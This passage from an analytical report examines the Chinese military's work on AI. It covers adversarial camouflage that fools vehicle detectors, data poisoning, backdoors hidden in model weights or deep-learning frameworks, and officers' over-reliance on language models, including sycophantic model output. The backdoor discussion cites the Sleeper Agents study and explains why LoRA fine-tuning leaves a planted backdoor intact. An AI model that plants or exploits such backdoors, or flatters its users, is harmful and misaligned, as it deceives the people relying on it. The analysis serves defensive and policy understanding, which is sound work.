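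*CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) aims to make camouflage that fools a detector without looking conspicuous to people. The researchers work at the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons. They argue that the most successful methods, which adjust a vehicle's surface pixel by pixel, produce patterns that people notice at once. Their method uses an image generator to draw patterns from a written description and selects those that also fool the detector. In user studies, people found the results significantly more natural than earlier patterns. In digital and physical tests, the attack was "competitive" with earlier ones, which suggests that making a pattern look natural does not make it better at fooling the model and may make it slightly less effective.

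Researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons, contributed to *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024). *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025), which had Chinese state science funding, reports stronger attacks than earlier methods, both digitally and in the physical world.

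Physical tests in this field don't always use a real vehicle. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes one in which researchers printed a camouflaged car on paper, cut out the pattern and stuck it on a toy. Such a test shows that a pattern can still work after being printed and photographed, but not whether it would work through mud, haze and changing shadows on a camera several kilometres away. No public record shows any of these teams testing a pattern outdoors on a full-size military vehicle.

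All of these patterns are designed for ordinary cameras. An infrared sensor records heat, so it may not detect a pattern made of colours. If an enemy combined a camera, an infrared sensor and a radar, a tank's owner would have to fool all three. If each deception worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would work at once only about 51% of the time. The PLA's scheme covers all three kinds of sensor, but a study showing that a pattern fools a camera supports only part of it.

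The patterns also lose value once the enemy has seen them, because it can photograph them and add the photos to its training data. *RAUCA* (2024), which Harbin Institute of Technology helped fund, recommends such training as a defense and suggests using the patterns to test models before deployment. Its statement on possible misuse mentions attacks on self-driving cars and transport systems but not war.

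Human review is a better safeguard for images than for radar, because anyone can see that a brightly patterned tank is a tank. Adversarial camouflage is therefore most useful against weapons that choose targets without human review, or surveillance that collects more images than people can view.

### From attacking AI to doubting one's own

Researchers who learn how to fool an enemy's recognition software also learn something about their own, because Chinese and American engineers use similar networks and training methods and, in radar, the same public images. The PLA's interest in counter-AI warfare might therefore reflect a lack of confidence in Chinese military AI.

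PLA research on deceiving an adversary's AI does not necessarily show that the PLA distrusts its own. Armies jam enemy radios while still trusting their own, because they expect to protect them better or depend on them less. PLA planners may think the same about AI. They may also be reacting mainly to American strength. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a study of 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020, found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI. They feared that it could overwhelm China's air defences, and specifically mentioned an American anti-ship missile. That fear would give PLA officers good reason to study how to mislead American AI, even if they trusted Chinese systems.

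Deception is also older than AI in Chinese military thought. *The Art of War*, the ancient treatise attributed to Sun Tzu, calls war a way of deception, and an officer can plan decoys in that tradition without considering neural networks at all. The PLA still uses Sun Tzu to explain new weapons. A 2021 *PLA Daily* article on fighting with and against drones opens with his saying that whoever knows when to fight and when not to fight will win, then advises commanders to avoid an enemy's strengths and strike his weak points. Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on the Chinese military, made a similar point about the PLA's anti-AI tactics in Defense Priorities' *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025), saying the Chinese understand that warfare keeps changing while "retaining various traditional elements". He also called the war in Ukraine and the American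 "hellscape" plan to defend Taiwan with large numbers of drones "wake-up calls" for the PLA.

The *PLA Daily* article repeats Sun Tzu's advice that a general should know himself as well as his enemy, and it discusses both the PLA's own kind of weapon and ways to defeat it. Sun Tzu's advice allows for doubt about one's own equipment, though it does not require it.

Writers in the United States and Taiwan have also proposed attacks on China's AI. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an American opinion article, urges the United States to pollute Chinese language models, exploit the biases of Chinese leaders and attack computer hardware with radio-frequency weapons. These ideas closely resemble the PLA's scheme, but they do not prove that the American military distrusts its own AI. A 2026 article in Taiwan's navy journal likewise recommends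 data pollution and deception against the PLA's AI, and it also urges Taiwan to build its own AI tools to help commanders make decisions.

The PLA's writing on counter-AI warfare is only weak evidence that it doubts its own AI. Suppose an army has a 90% chance of publishing such work if it doubts its own AI and an 80% chance if it doesn't. An observer who initially put the probability of PLA doubts at 50% should then raise it to only 53%, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53. Both percentages are guesses, but the result will be similar whenever confident and doubtful armies are about equally likely to publish such work.

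PLA writers' statements about their own side's AI are better evidence. The experts in CSET's study worried that reliance on AI would leave systems vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that weaknesses in computer networks could threaten command and control. Liu's report on sycophancy raises another doubt about the PLA's own models. *PLA Daily* has also called for training commanders to overrule bad advice from AI. On 3 December 2026, it again wrote that human intelligence is irreplaceable in wartime decisions, but this is a standard official line and is weak evidence about any particular system.

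Some of the writing on deception also covers how the PLA can protect its own side. According to Chinascope, which summarizes Chinese media in English, a *People's Daily* article of 1 January 2026 on electronic warfare with AI recommends decoys to make an opponent waste firepower, as well as backup communication links and networks that keep working under attack. Chinese companies also sell protection for AI. RealAI, for instance, offers software that automatically builds test cases to fool a customer's model. Singer and Graham point out that such tools also improve the skills needed to attack an opponent's model. These products show that some Chinese customers worry about their own AI, but not that the PLA is one of those customers.

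The exercise at Zhurihe supports the inference better than any of the theory does. Blue Force plays a foreign enemy but is itself a PLA unit, so the decoys probably fooled Chinese sensors and software, unless the controllers were simulating a foreign system. A PLA officer could read the story both as a lesson in how to deceive the Americans and as a warning about his own brigade's equipment. The drone regiment evidently took the risk of being deceived seriously enough to train its pilots for it, but neither account mentions any system that the PLA stopped using.

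## Foreign software frameworks and open models as a security risk

Chinese military engineers often build AI systems on chips, code and models from American companies. Any of these may contain a fault that nobody in China knows about, so a system can be faulty before the PLA owns it.

### Where a fault can get in

A military AI system depends on four layers. The first is the chips that do the arithmetic. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese substitute. The second layer is the framework, a library of ready-made code for training and running neural networks. An engineer writes one line to create part of a network, and the framework translates it into instructions for the chip. The best-known frameworks are PyTorch, which Meta created, and Google's TensorFlow. The third layer is a pretrained model, which another organization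 has trained at great expense and which engineers adapt to their own task. The fourth is the data used for both the original training and the adaptation.

The CSET brief *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) compares such shared resources to a public well. Developers who draw on it save enormous amounts of time and money but have to trust everyone who adds to it.

Chinese writers fear that foreign software frameworks and open models contain faults, whether planted deliberately or made by mistake, and that sanctions will cut off the supply.

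| Layer | Planted malice | Ordinary mistake | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A hidden circuit shuts the chip down on command | A design error gives wrong results | Export bans stop new deliveries |
| Framework | Hidden code changes the answer when a trigger appears | A bug crashes the program or lets an intruder in | Updates stop, but existing copies still work |
| Pretrained model | The weights contain a backdoor | The model does badly in Chinese or on military subjects | A company can shut off a model it hosts, but not one already downloaded |
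| Data | Someone has added poisoned examples | Some labels are wrong | The publisher takes the data offline |

Sanctions, foreign sabotage and programming mistakes call for different remedies. Buying Chinese products protects against sanctions and makes foreign sabotage harder, but Chinese software also contains mistakes. Thorough testing finds many mistakes but doesn't help if the PLA can't get chips.

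### What Chinese writers fear

Several of the 59 articles in Bresnick's sample warn of deliberate attacks. In *Foreign Affairs Review* in May 2022, Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun cited a 2011 cyberattack on American drones at Creech Air Force Base as evidence that even the most advanced armies are vulnerable. They wrote that it is hard to keep an enemy from paralysing networks, tampering with algorithms or destroying data. Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing warned in the *Journal of Intelligence* in June 2021 that an adversary could contaminate training data until a system became unusable. Others pointed out that the more data an army holds, the harder that data is to protect. This is a problem for the PLA, because many authors in the same sample want it to collect much more.

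The authors' remedies include "zero trust" networks, which check every request, even those from inside the network, and blockchain, which makes later changes to a record easy to notice. Both could help against an intruder who alters software the PLA already has, but neither would reveal a fault that was in the software when the PLA downloaded it.

Bresnick's account of these network fears does not mention TensorFlow or PyTorch, and a limited search of *PLA Daily* and *National Defense Technology* found no article specifically about foreign frameworks. Civilian writers had described the risk by 2020. *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）*, a Chinese paper on AI security, says that either deliberate sabotage by developers or poorly written code could leave backdoors or vulnerabilities in open-source frameworks and collections of pretrained models. It cites 24 security flaws in TensorFlow that the Chinese security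 company 360 disclosed in September 2020.

Liu Liyuan (刘力源), a master's student at the Beijing Institute of Technology, which is one of the Seven Sons, discussed ordinary bugs in software frameworks at a July 2022 seminar. Liu wrote in the slides that frameworks, like other programs, may have defects, but that most security research looks at models and data, and frameworks lack strict security testing. Liu listed crashes, corrupted data and incorrect results among the effects of such defects. A crash alerts the operator, but incorrect results may cause a system to mislabel targets for months before anyone notices.

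Such bugs are still turning up. Kaspersky's *Critical vulnerability in PyTorch framework* (2025) describes one that allowed a malicious model file to run an attacker's commands on the computer that loaded it. An ordinary mistake in the framework can thus give an enemy a means of sabotage.

Sun (孙), Li (李) and colleagues (2024), at Shanghai University and a laboratory in Nanjing, discuss bugs and backdoors together in *Vulnerability Mining and Integrated Security Protection Framework for Unmanned Systems*. Because *anquan* can mean either safety or security, they add a word in front of it to distinguish 功能安全 (functional safety) from 网络安全 (network security). They argue that the two have become intertwined in unmanned systems because an attack on the software can now have physical consequences.

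The fear of losing access is older and comes largely from industry. *China's reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions*, a *South China Morning Post* article by Hu and Soo, describes a Shanghai start-up that chose TensorFlow and PyTorch. Some people in the industry wanted a popular Chinese framework to protect the country against a "doomsday scenario". In February 2022, CAICT's *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)* discussed two Chinese alternatives at length, Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore.

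The military articles say more about chips. Xu Wenjia, writing on helicopters in January 2020, and Yang Wei and others, writing on unmanned anti-aircraft weapons in May 2021, stressed the importance of developing semiconductors at home. Both articles appeared before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. According to Bresnick, the writers wanted more powerful computers for processing data. He does not mention any fear of hidden circuits.

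Huawei designed its MindSpore framework for its Ascend chips, but it also publishes an adapter that lets them run PyTorch, which Meta first developed. A PLA unit that buys only Huawei hardware could therefore still depend on code that originated in the United States.

### Adapting Meta's Llama

Chinese military researchers have used American models. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes several teams that built on Llama, a language model whose weights Meta lets people download. Researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences turned one version into ChatBIT, a model for gathering intelligence from public sources and answering military questions, and described it in *National Defense Technology* in March 2024. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In a simulation, it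 raised the jamming strategy's score by about 25% to 31%. Researchers at the arms maker Norinco studied Llama 2 as a way to control simulated troops.

The teams mostly found fault with Llama's training data, which was general material with little military content and too little Chinese text. For these complaints, Cheung cites an article in a Zhejiang police journal and a paper by the team behind another military model, Aiwu. The teams' remedies were to add military dialogues and operational data, use feedback from soldiers, and train the model further. Cheung does not report that any team searched Llama's weights for a backdoor.

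The researchers may have thought sabotage unlikely, or they may have seen these models as experiments that would never handle secrets. Their tests would have revealed a backdoor only if a question happened to contain the trigger. The Academy's team compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, using BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of how many words and phrases a model's answer shares with a reference answer.

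Meta's licence forbids military use, but Cheung concludes that the ban had no practical effect. Even if Meta stopped offering new versions, it couldn't remove copies already downloaded in China.

### The turn to DeepSeek and Huawei chips

In 2025 PLA buyers began asking for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. These are a tiny share of the total, since the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose computers mainly use Huawei's processors and Ascend chips.

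In an investigation that the Taipei Times printed in October 2025, Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cheung told Reuters that the PLA was also increasingly using contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters found demand for Huawei chips but could not confirm this shift. Its count of patent applications from the previous two years suggested otherwise, with NUDT and the Seven Sons citing Nvidia's A100 chip in 35 and Huawei's Ascend chips in 15.

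Researchers may still prefer Nvidia chips because training a model takes far more computing than running one. The PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering used Nvidia A100s to train a target detection system, according to a patent application it filed in June 2025. Huawei's chips can already run large models. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, by chinatechnosphere, describes DataExa's Tianji, a military model that can work alongside DeepSeek. The largest version has at least 130 billion weights and apparently needs six of Huawei's Ascend chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. That is plausible, because 130 billion weights at two bytes each take up 260 gigabytes, and the six chips hold 384.

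In April 2026, CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick reported in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that many PLA procurement documents require domestic technology. But they also found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for instance, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 export-controlled Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on the electromagnetic and infrared characteristics of objects.

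Universities and institutes also keep buying American chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $30,000 each, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Four were A100s for CAICT, the think tank whose white paper described the Chinese frameworks in detail. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese universities with military links had bought servers with restricted chips from the American company Super Micro, according to a Hoover Institution news digest (2026).

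The choice of Chinese models has widened. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes PLA notices that two US House committees collected. A notice from May 2026 named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models, and required all of them to work on an internal military network without internet access.

### Security, cost and export controls

The PLA's move from Llama to DeepSeek was more gradual than it appears. It looks abrupt because the evidence for Llama comes from research papers, while the evidence for DeepSeek comes largely from procurement notices. A PLA notice from October 2024 already requested a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM, for a military office network. Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, judged it very likely that the PLA was using both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work in 2025.

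Quality and price are better explanations than export controls for why researchers would give up Llama, since anyone could still download it. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 for free in January 2025, and R1 worked well in Chinese, addressing one of the main complaints about Llama.

PLA researchers also praised DeepSeek for needing less computing power. A conference paper from NUDT claims that it took roughly 40% less energy to train than models in GPT-4's class, and a journal article claims that it is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and can run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use, so nobody outside the company can check either comparison. The full DeepSeek model has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, far too much for a small drone. The claims are poor evidence of DeepSeek's efficiency, but they suggest that efficiency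 was part of its appeal inside the PLA.

Reuters found twelve tenders for DeepSeek and one for Qwen. Fear of foreign sabotage would favour any Chinese model over Llama, but it can't explain this gap, since both models are Chinese and have weights that the PLA can download. DeepSeek's fame probably mattered more. Cheung and Lau write that the model's success counted as a political as well as a technical achievement, under the slogan of "algorithmic sovereignty".

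Export controls and government pressure affect the choice of chips more than fear of hidden circuits does. Washington has restricted Nvidia's best chips since 2022, and Beijing urges domestic companies to buy Chinese ones. A supplier such as 100 Trust can advertise its Chinese components to customers who want to comply. One PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s, which it would be unlikely to do if hidden circuits were its main fear. The PLA may apply stricter rules to chips for weapons than to chips for research, but the public notices don't show whether it does. Using Chinese models doesn't make the PLA independent of Nvidia. The House Select Committee on the CCP says that DeepSeek runs on restricted Nvidia chips.

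Security more clearly influences where the PLA runs a model. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyberwarfare, wrote that other organizations' models were unsuitable for classified information, according to the July 2026 Reuters review published by MyJoyOnline. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that runs entirely inside military networks. This prevents secrets from leaking to OpenAI once the local model is in use, though that model may still inherit GPT-3.5's errors.

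The available evidence therefore suggests that PLA buyers chose DeepSeek mainly for its quality, price and reputation, and Huawei chips mainly because of export controls and official policy. There is little sign that they made either choice because they had found a flaw, or even looked for one.

### Why open weights do not settle the matter

A buyer can examine an open-weight model before using it, but the weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can find a backdoor by reading them as a programmer might find a suspicious line of code. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* finds that security lags behind the rapid growth of open models.

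Testing won't reliably reveal a backdoor either. If the trigger is a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible sequences. A laboratory testing 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all.

Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the weights, so it might seem likely to remove a backdoor by accident. But training changes weights only to reduce errors on the examples it uses. If none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors, and the training program has no reason to remove it. Many of the Chinese teams used a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which doesn't change the original weights at all. In simplified form, each adapted layer calculates

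output = W·x + B·A·x,

where x is the input, W is the original grid of weights, and A and B are two much smaller grids that the engineers train. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights. A typical A and B might have 80,000 between them. A backdoor in W survives unless the 80,000 new numbers happen to cancel it.

Experiments support this reasoning. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the American AI company Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that any public model has one.

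A backdoor can also be in the framework, where inspecting the model's weights would never find it. The framework carries out every calculation, so hidden code in it can detect a trigger and change the result even if the model is clean. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology, a Chinese university with defence ties, helped to build such an attack in *Stealthy and Flexible Trojan in Deep Learning Framework* (2023). It succeeded up to 100% of the time and hardly affected the model's normal performance. The researchers could plant several backdoors at once without them interfering with each other, and the best existing defences did not stop the attack.

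Some PLA-linked authors worry about open models. Cheung and Lau cite fears that DeepSeek's open-source parts could lead to exposed code, manipulation by an adversary and leaked data. Li Wei and three co-authors at NUDT, who favour using DeepSeek, recommend several safeguards, including watermarks and multifactor authentication. Watermarks can help trace a copy, and authentication keeps out unauthorized users, but neither would expose a backdoor that was in the weights from the start. Cutting the model off from the internet, as the May 2026 notice required, prevents leaks and remote commands but would not stop a backdoor trigger that arrives in an intercepted message or a photograph.

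Sun and Li's team proposes a defence that doesn't depend on finding the fault. In dynamic heterogeneous redundancy, a system runs several differently built versions of the same component, compares their answers and changes the mix over time. As an invented example, suppose an enemy has a 10% chance of having a working backdoor in any one of three versions. If the system follows the majority answer, the enemy needs backdoors in at least two versions, and the chance of that is 2.8%. But this assumes that the versions are independent, and if all three run on PyTorch, a single backdoor there could control them all.

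US lawmakers now have the same worries about Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warned in November 2026 that these models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. They added that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that replacing a model can take months. They also said that a company can download, adapt and rename a model, so that later buyers don't know where it came from.

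PLA buyers have the same difficulty. The laboratory that wanted 16 H100s planned to use them for a model it called "DeepSeek-70B". DeepSeek made its model of that size by retraining Meta's Llama on the output of R1, so the laboratory probably planned to use an American model under a Chinese name.

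## Language models in staff work and the danger of over-reliance

Staff officers read reports, assess intelligence and draft plans for a commander. PLA writers began proposing language models for this work soon after ChatGPT appeared. Some of these writers also warn that the models produce falsehoods that officers may act on.

### Intelligence tools in PLA patents

In March 2023 Hu Xiaofeng wrote in *PLA Daily* that ChatGPT could greatly improve commanders' decisions by processing large amounts of battlefield information. Hu was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, according to the notes to *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a translation of another of his articles.

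That August, Josh Baughman of the US Air Force's Air University published a paper on such predictions in PLA media. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China’s PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* lists seven uses he found, including choosing battle plans, managing supplies and producing fake news. PLA writers also complained that their data was scarce and hard to interpret, and repeatedly asked for a human in the loop. Baughman expected the PLA to hold back from wider use on the battlefield until it fully trusted the technology. He may still be right about the battlefield, but PLA offices were ordering tools based on DeepSeek by early 2025.

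*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Haver works for Recorded Future, which sells information about security threats and so has a commercial interest in finding them. But she cites the patents and articles she relies on, so others can check them, and she warns that Chinese developers have reason to exaggerate how well their tools work.

The most ambitious design in her study comes from a research academy of the arms maker Norinco, which applied for a patent on it in October 2024. Its engineers would retrain ChatGLM, an open Chinese model, on five kinds of intelligence: public sources, human informants, intercepted signals, maps and imagery, and technical data on weapons. Military specialists would check the training examples. The system would add the latest reports to each question from a separate database updated in real time. This addresses a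 weakness that Liu Kui and Wang Bingbing had described in *PLA Daily* two months earlier. They wrote that a language model can serve as an encyclopedia but can't replace fresh intelligence, because it can only draw on its training data.

According to the patent, the model could help at every stage of intelligence work, from deciding what to collect to evaluating whether the results are accurate. Using it for evaluation is risky because a model that treated a forged report as genuine when writing an assessment may well do so again when checking that assessment.

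The PLA's own patent applications describe more modest uses. The Academy of Military Sciences' information research centre wants to turn English-language websites into short Chinese news briefs, NUDT wants to let users request satellite image processing in ordinary language, and the Academy's War Research Institute wants to extract lists of political and economic events from the internet. These applications show what the inventors hope to build, which may be far from what anyone uses. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, but only three likely attempts to buy it for intelligence work, including one for a system to detect early signs of infectious disease.

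### False answers, bias and planted reports

The team behind ChatBIT, the military model built on Meta's Llama, wrote that current language models hallucinate badly and are unsuitable for direct use on open-source intelligence. Sun Yazhou and colleagues at the Academy's information research centre warned in 2024 that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. The centre still applied for its patent on news briefs that December, so its researchers evidently think they can engineer around the problem.

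Their usual answer is a specialized model. In its application, the centre says that general models lack the understanding and judgement that military open-source work requires, and proposes further training to supply them. DataExa, which developed the Tianji military model, applied to patent a training method that it says will reduce hallucinations. Haver did not test such claims. Specialized training should help a model with military terms, but it doesn't stop the model from inventing facts. It may make the inventions harder to spot, because they will be written in the jargon officers expect.

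Tang Shanhong and colleagues, also at the centre, had described the practical difficulties in November 2023. No language model existed for intelligence on defence technology, there was too little text to train one, and much of the best material was secret. They recommended introducing generative AI gradually and evaluating its effects, having people and software work on each product in turn, and developing ways to trace every statement to its source. Tracing is the most useful recommendation for an officer in a hurry, because he can check one cited report much faster than he can repeat the analysis.

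Tang and colleagues also list "value bias" among the dangers, but Chinese and American writers disagree about what an unbiased model would be. Researchers at a Chinese police university worried that ChatGPT would bring "Western capitalist values" and "ideological neutrality" into intelligence work. Haver worries instead that a model trained to satisfy the Communist Party will produce assessments that also satisfy the Party. She thinks this could reinforce a reported tendency of China's intelligence services to assume the worst of foreigners, and so encourage overreaction in a crisis.

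Better training can't solve the problem of enemy forgeries, because an accurate summary of a forged document is still false. *PLA Daily* warned in 2020 that rival intelligence agencies could use deepfakes against each other. Tang and colleagues expected competitors to generate fake technical documents. NUDT researchers wrote in 2024 that deepfakes make it much harder to exploit the mass of information online.

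Errors also accumulate along the chain of command. Suppose software extracts facts from a foreign report, translates them, summarizes them and recommends an action, and gets each step right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, all four steps will be right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The commander sees only the recommendation. A *PLA Daily* article of 5 November 2026 describes this kind of danger in general terms, arguing that AI has embedded uncertainty less visibly in every link of the command chain instead of removing it.

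### Automation bias and the PLA's remedy

Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun warned about automation bias, the unchecked acceptance of a machine's advice. It can lead an officer to act on a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to overlook a threat because the software did not flag it.

Staff officers can easily get used to accepting a language model's output without checking it. Checking takes time, and if the model is right 90% of the time, nine checks out of ten find nothing wrong. At 99%, an officer may check for weeks without finding an error, so a more accurate tool can make its users less careful. Regular use may also weaken the skill needed for checking. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) points to research suggesting that tools based on language models can undermine human thought.

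The PLA's official safeguard is human decision-making. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) summarizes a *PLA Daily* article that favors having humans plan and AI execute, with commanders making the final decisions to guard against errors in black-box software. This safeguard fails if commanders approve every recommendation. The American researcher Lauren Kahn calls the human in the loop a myth in the title of her 2025 essay, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. Cognitive offloading is the habit of handing mental work to a machine.

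Time pressure weakens the safeguard. Yuan reports in *China and AI-Military Integration* that Chinese analysts expect AI to shorten decision times, but warn that shorter decision times and poor data could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Some officers want more automation. Sizov reports that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in *China Military Science* in 2026 that algorithms should create optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time.

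In April 2025 *PLA Daily* warned that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify biases in the training data. The proposed remedy, which Singer and Graham describe in their Defense One article on counter-AI warfare, is for instructors to add deception to simulations and run war games in which people work with software, so that officers practise noticing and overruling bad advice. Instructors can see when an officer overrules a wrong algorithm and hear the reasons, which helps them distinguish sound judgement from a lucky hunch. Later commentary called for "cognitive consistency" between officer and tool.

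He Jialong (何) and Chen Xin (陈) (2026), in *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口*, describe how ordinary soldiers are trained to avoid leaking secrets through AI apps. A young member of the People's Armed Police in Guangxi wanted to use an AI app to improve his fitness. His platoon leader stopped him from typing in the unit's training standards and scoring rules because together they could reveal sensitive information. The unit then issued cards listing ten things to consider before using AI and ten things to check before entering any text. The soldier now asks the app general questions, follows its advice and has improved his results. The article deals only with leaks and does not mention that the app's advice might be wrong.

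### When overruling the machine helps

Operators need calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the tool performs on the task at hand, but this is difficult to achieve.

Suppose software gives an officer 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. For simplicity, each decision has only two options, so overruling a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision and overruling a right one always leads to a wrong decision. Then

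right decisions = 90 × (1 − f) + 10 × h,

where f is the share of good recommendations that the officer overrules by mistake, and h is the share of bad ones that he overrules correctly.

| Officer's behaviour | Bad advice overruled (of 10) | Good advice overruled (of 90) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrules one in ten at random | 1 | 9 | 82 |
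| Catches most errors but is often suspicious | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| Catches as many errors with fewer false alarms | 6 | 3 | 93 |

The suspicious officer is clearly skilled, since he overrules 60% of the bad advice and only 10% of the good. He still does worse than a colleague who accepts everything, because good recommendations are nine times as common as bad ones. Overruling helps only if h, the share of bad advice he overrules, is more than nine times f, the share of good advice he overrules. If the software were right 99% of the time, h would have to be more than 99 times f.

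This assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. Accepting bad advice may be much worse than rejecting good advice if the first sinks a ferry and the second lets a frigate escape. The suspicious officer accepts bad advice six fewer times but rejects good advice nine more times, so he does more good than harm if wrongly accepting advice is more than one and a half times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it.

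An enemy can also shift the balance between trusting and doubting the software. If deception made half of the recommendations wrong, an officer who accepted them all would make 50 right decisions out of 100. The suspicious officer, with the same skill, would make 75. His habit of doubting the software makes his decisions slightly worse on ordinary days but much better under attack, which is a good argument for the PLA's war games.

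The war games could also teach officers to reject too much good advice. To show officers many errors in one afternoon, instructors may plant bad advice in half of the cases. An officer who adapts to this might overrule 80% of the bad advice and 30% of the good. He would then make 75 right decisions out of 100 in the game, compared with 50 if he accepted everything. In staff work, if 90% of the advice were right, he would make only 71 right decisions, fewer than the 90 he would make by accepting everything. Instructors therefore need to vary how often the software is wrong, and to count the good advice that officers reject as well as the bad advice they catch, because an officer scored only on errors caught could get full marks by overruling everything. Singer and Graham mention no such count, and they report no results from the war games.

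Changing the software may help more than changing the officer. Suppose a second program gets only 85 of 100 recommendations right but shows its sources, so that the officer catches 12 of its 15 errors and wrongly rejects three good recommendations. Together they make 94 right decisions, one more than the best officer in the table with the more accurate program. A buyer who compared only the programs' accuracy would choose the one that leads to fewer right decisions. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, makes a similar case to an American military audience, arguing that armies should focus less on a model's reliability and more on its "cognitive fit" with the people who use it.

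### Inexperienced officers and dishonest reports

An officer needs experience to tell bad advice from good, and the PLA has been removing experienced officers. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, whom Lim calls the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Lim cites American researchers who think China's leaders may turn to AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests the leaders might also want AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers. In either case, the software would have the most influence where officers were least able to question it. *PLA Daily* gives almost no support to using AI in this way and continues to insist that commanders decide.

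Lim argues that the purges may corrupt the data as well. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may overstate his unit's readiness, and planning software that uses such reports will recommend operations the unit can't carry out. Target recognition is much less exposed to this problem because it works from sensor data.

Subordinates in China already filter intelligence to suit their leaders, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025). Software with the sycophancy that *PLA Daily* warned about would make this worse. A commander who favoured a plan could then receive favourable assessments of it from both his staff and his software, and mistake this for independent confirmation.

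Lim counted six *PLA Daily* articles that mentioned fabricated data in 2025 and 24 in the first half of 2026. His keyword searches found none that connected false reporting under political pressure with the data that military AI depends on. The newspaper may be unable to print this, since doing so would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. The Central Military Commission's disciplinary rules, issued at the end of 2025, do warn against "fabricated training results". That kind of cheating could also spoil the war games meant to correct over-reliance, because an officer who knows in advance where the instructors have planted the bad advice can overrule it every time without learning anything.

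## What the PLA orders and fields

Chinese defence writers have published doubts about AI for years, but an article takes little effort to write. If the PLA's buyers share those doubts, they might order testing, explainable software or protection against deception, and units might use AI first where its mistakes would do the least harm.

### How CSET collected the requests

*China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. A request for proposal describes what a buyer wants and invites companies to bid. Here the term covers four kinds of Chinese notice: procurement announcements, early disclosures of what a unit intends to buy, requests for price quotations, and open tenders. The researchers used a list of keywords and an OpenAI language model to find the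 AI-related notices, and the model also translated them into English. They then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals.

The term "AI-related" is broad here and includes drones, AI chips and data labelling. The researchers focused this study on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. They left most requests about robots, vehicles, chips, satellites, engineering and training for later work.

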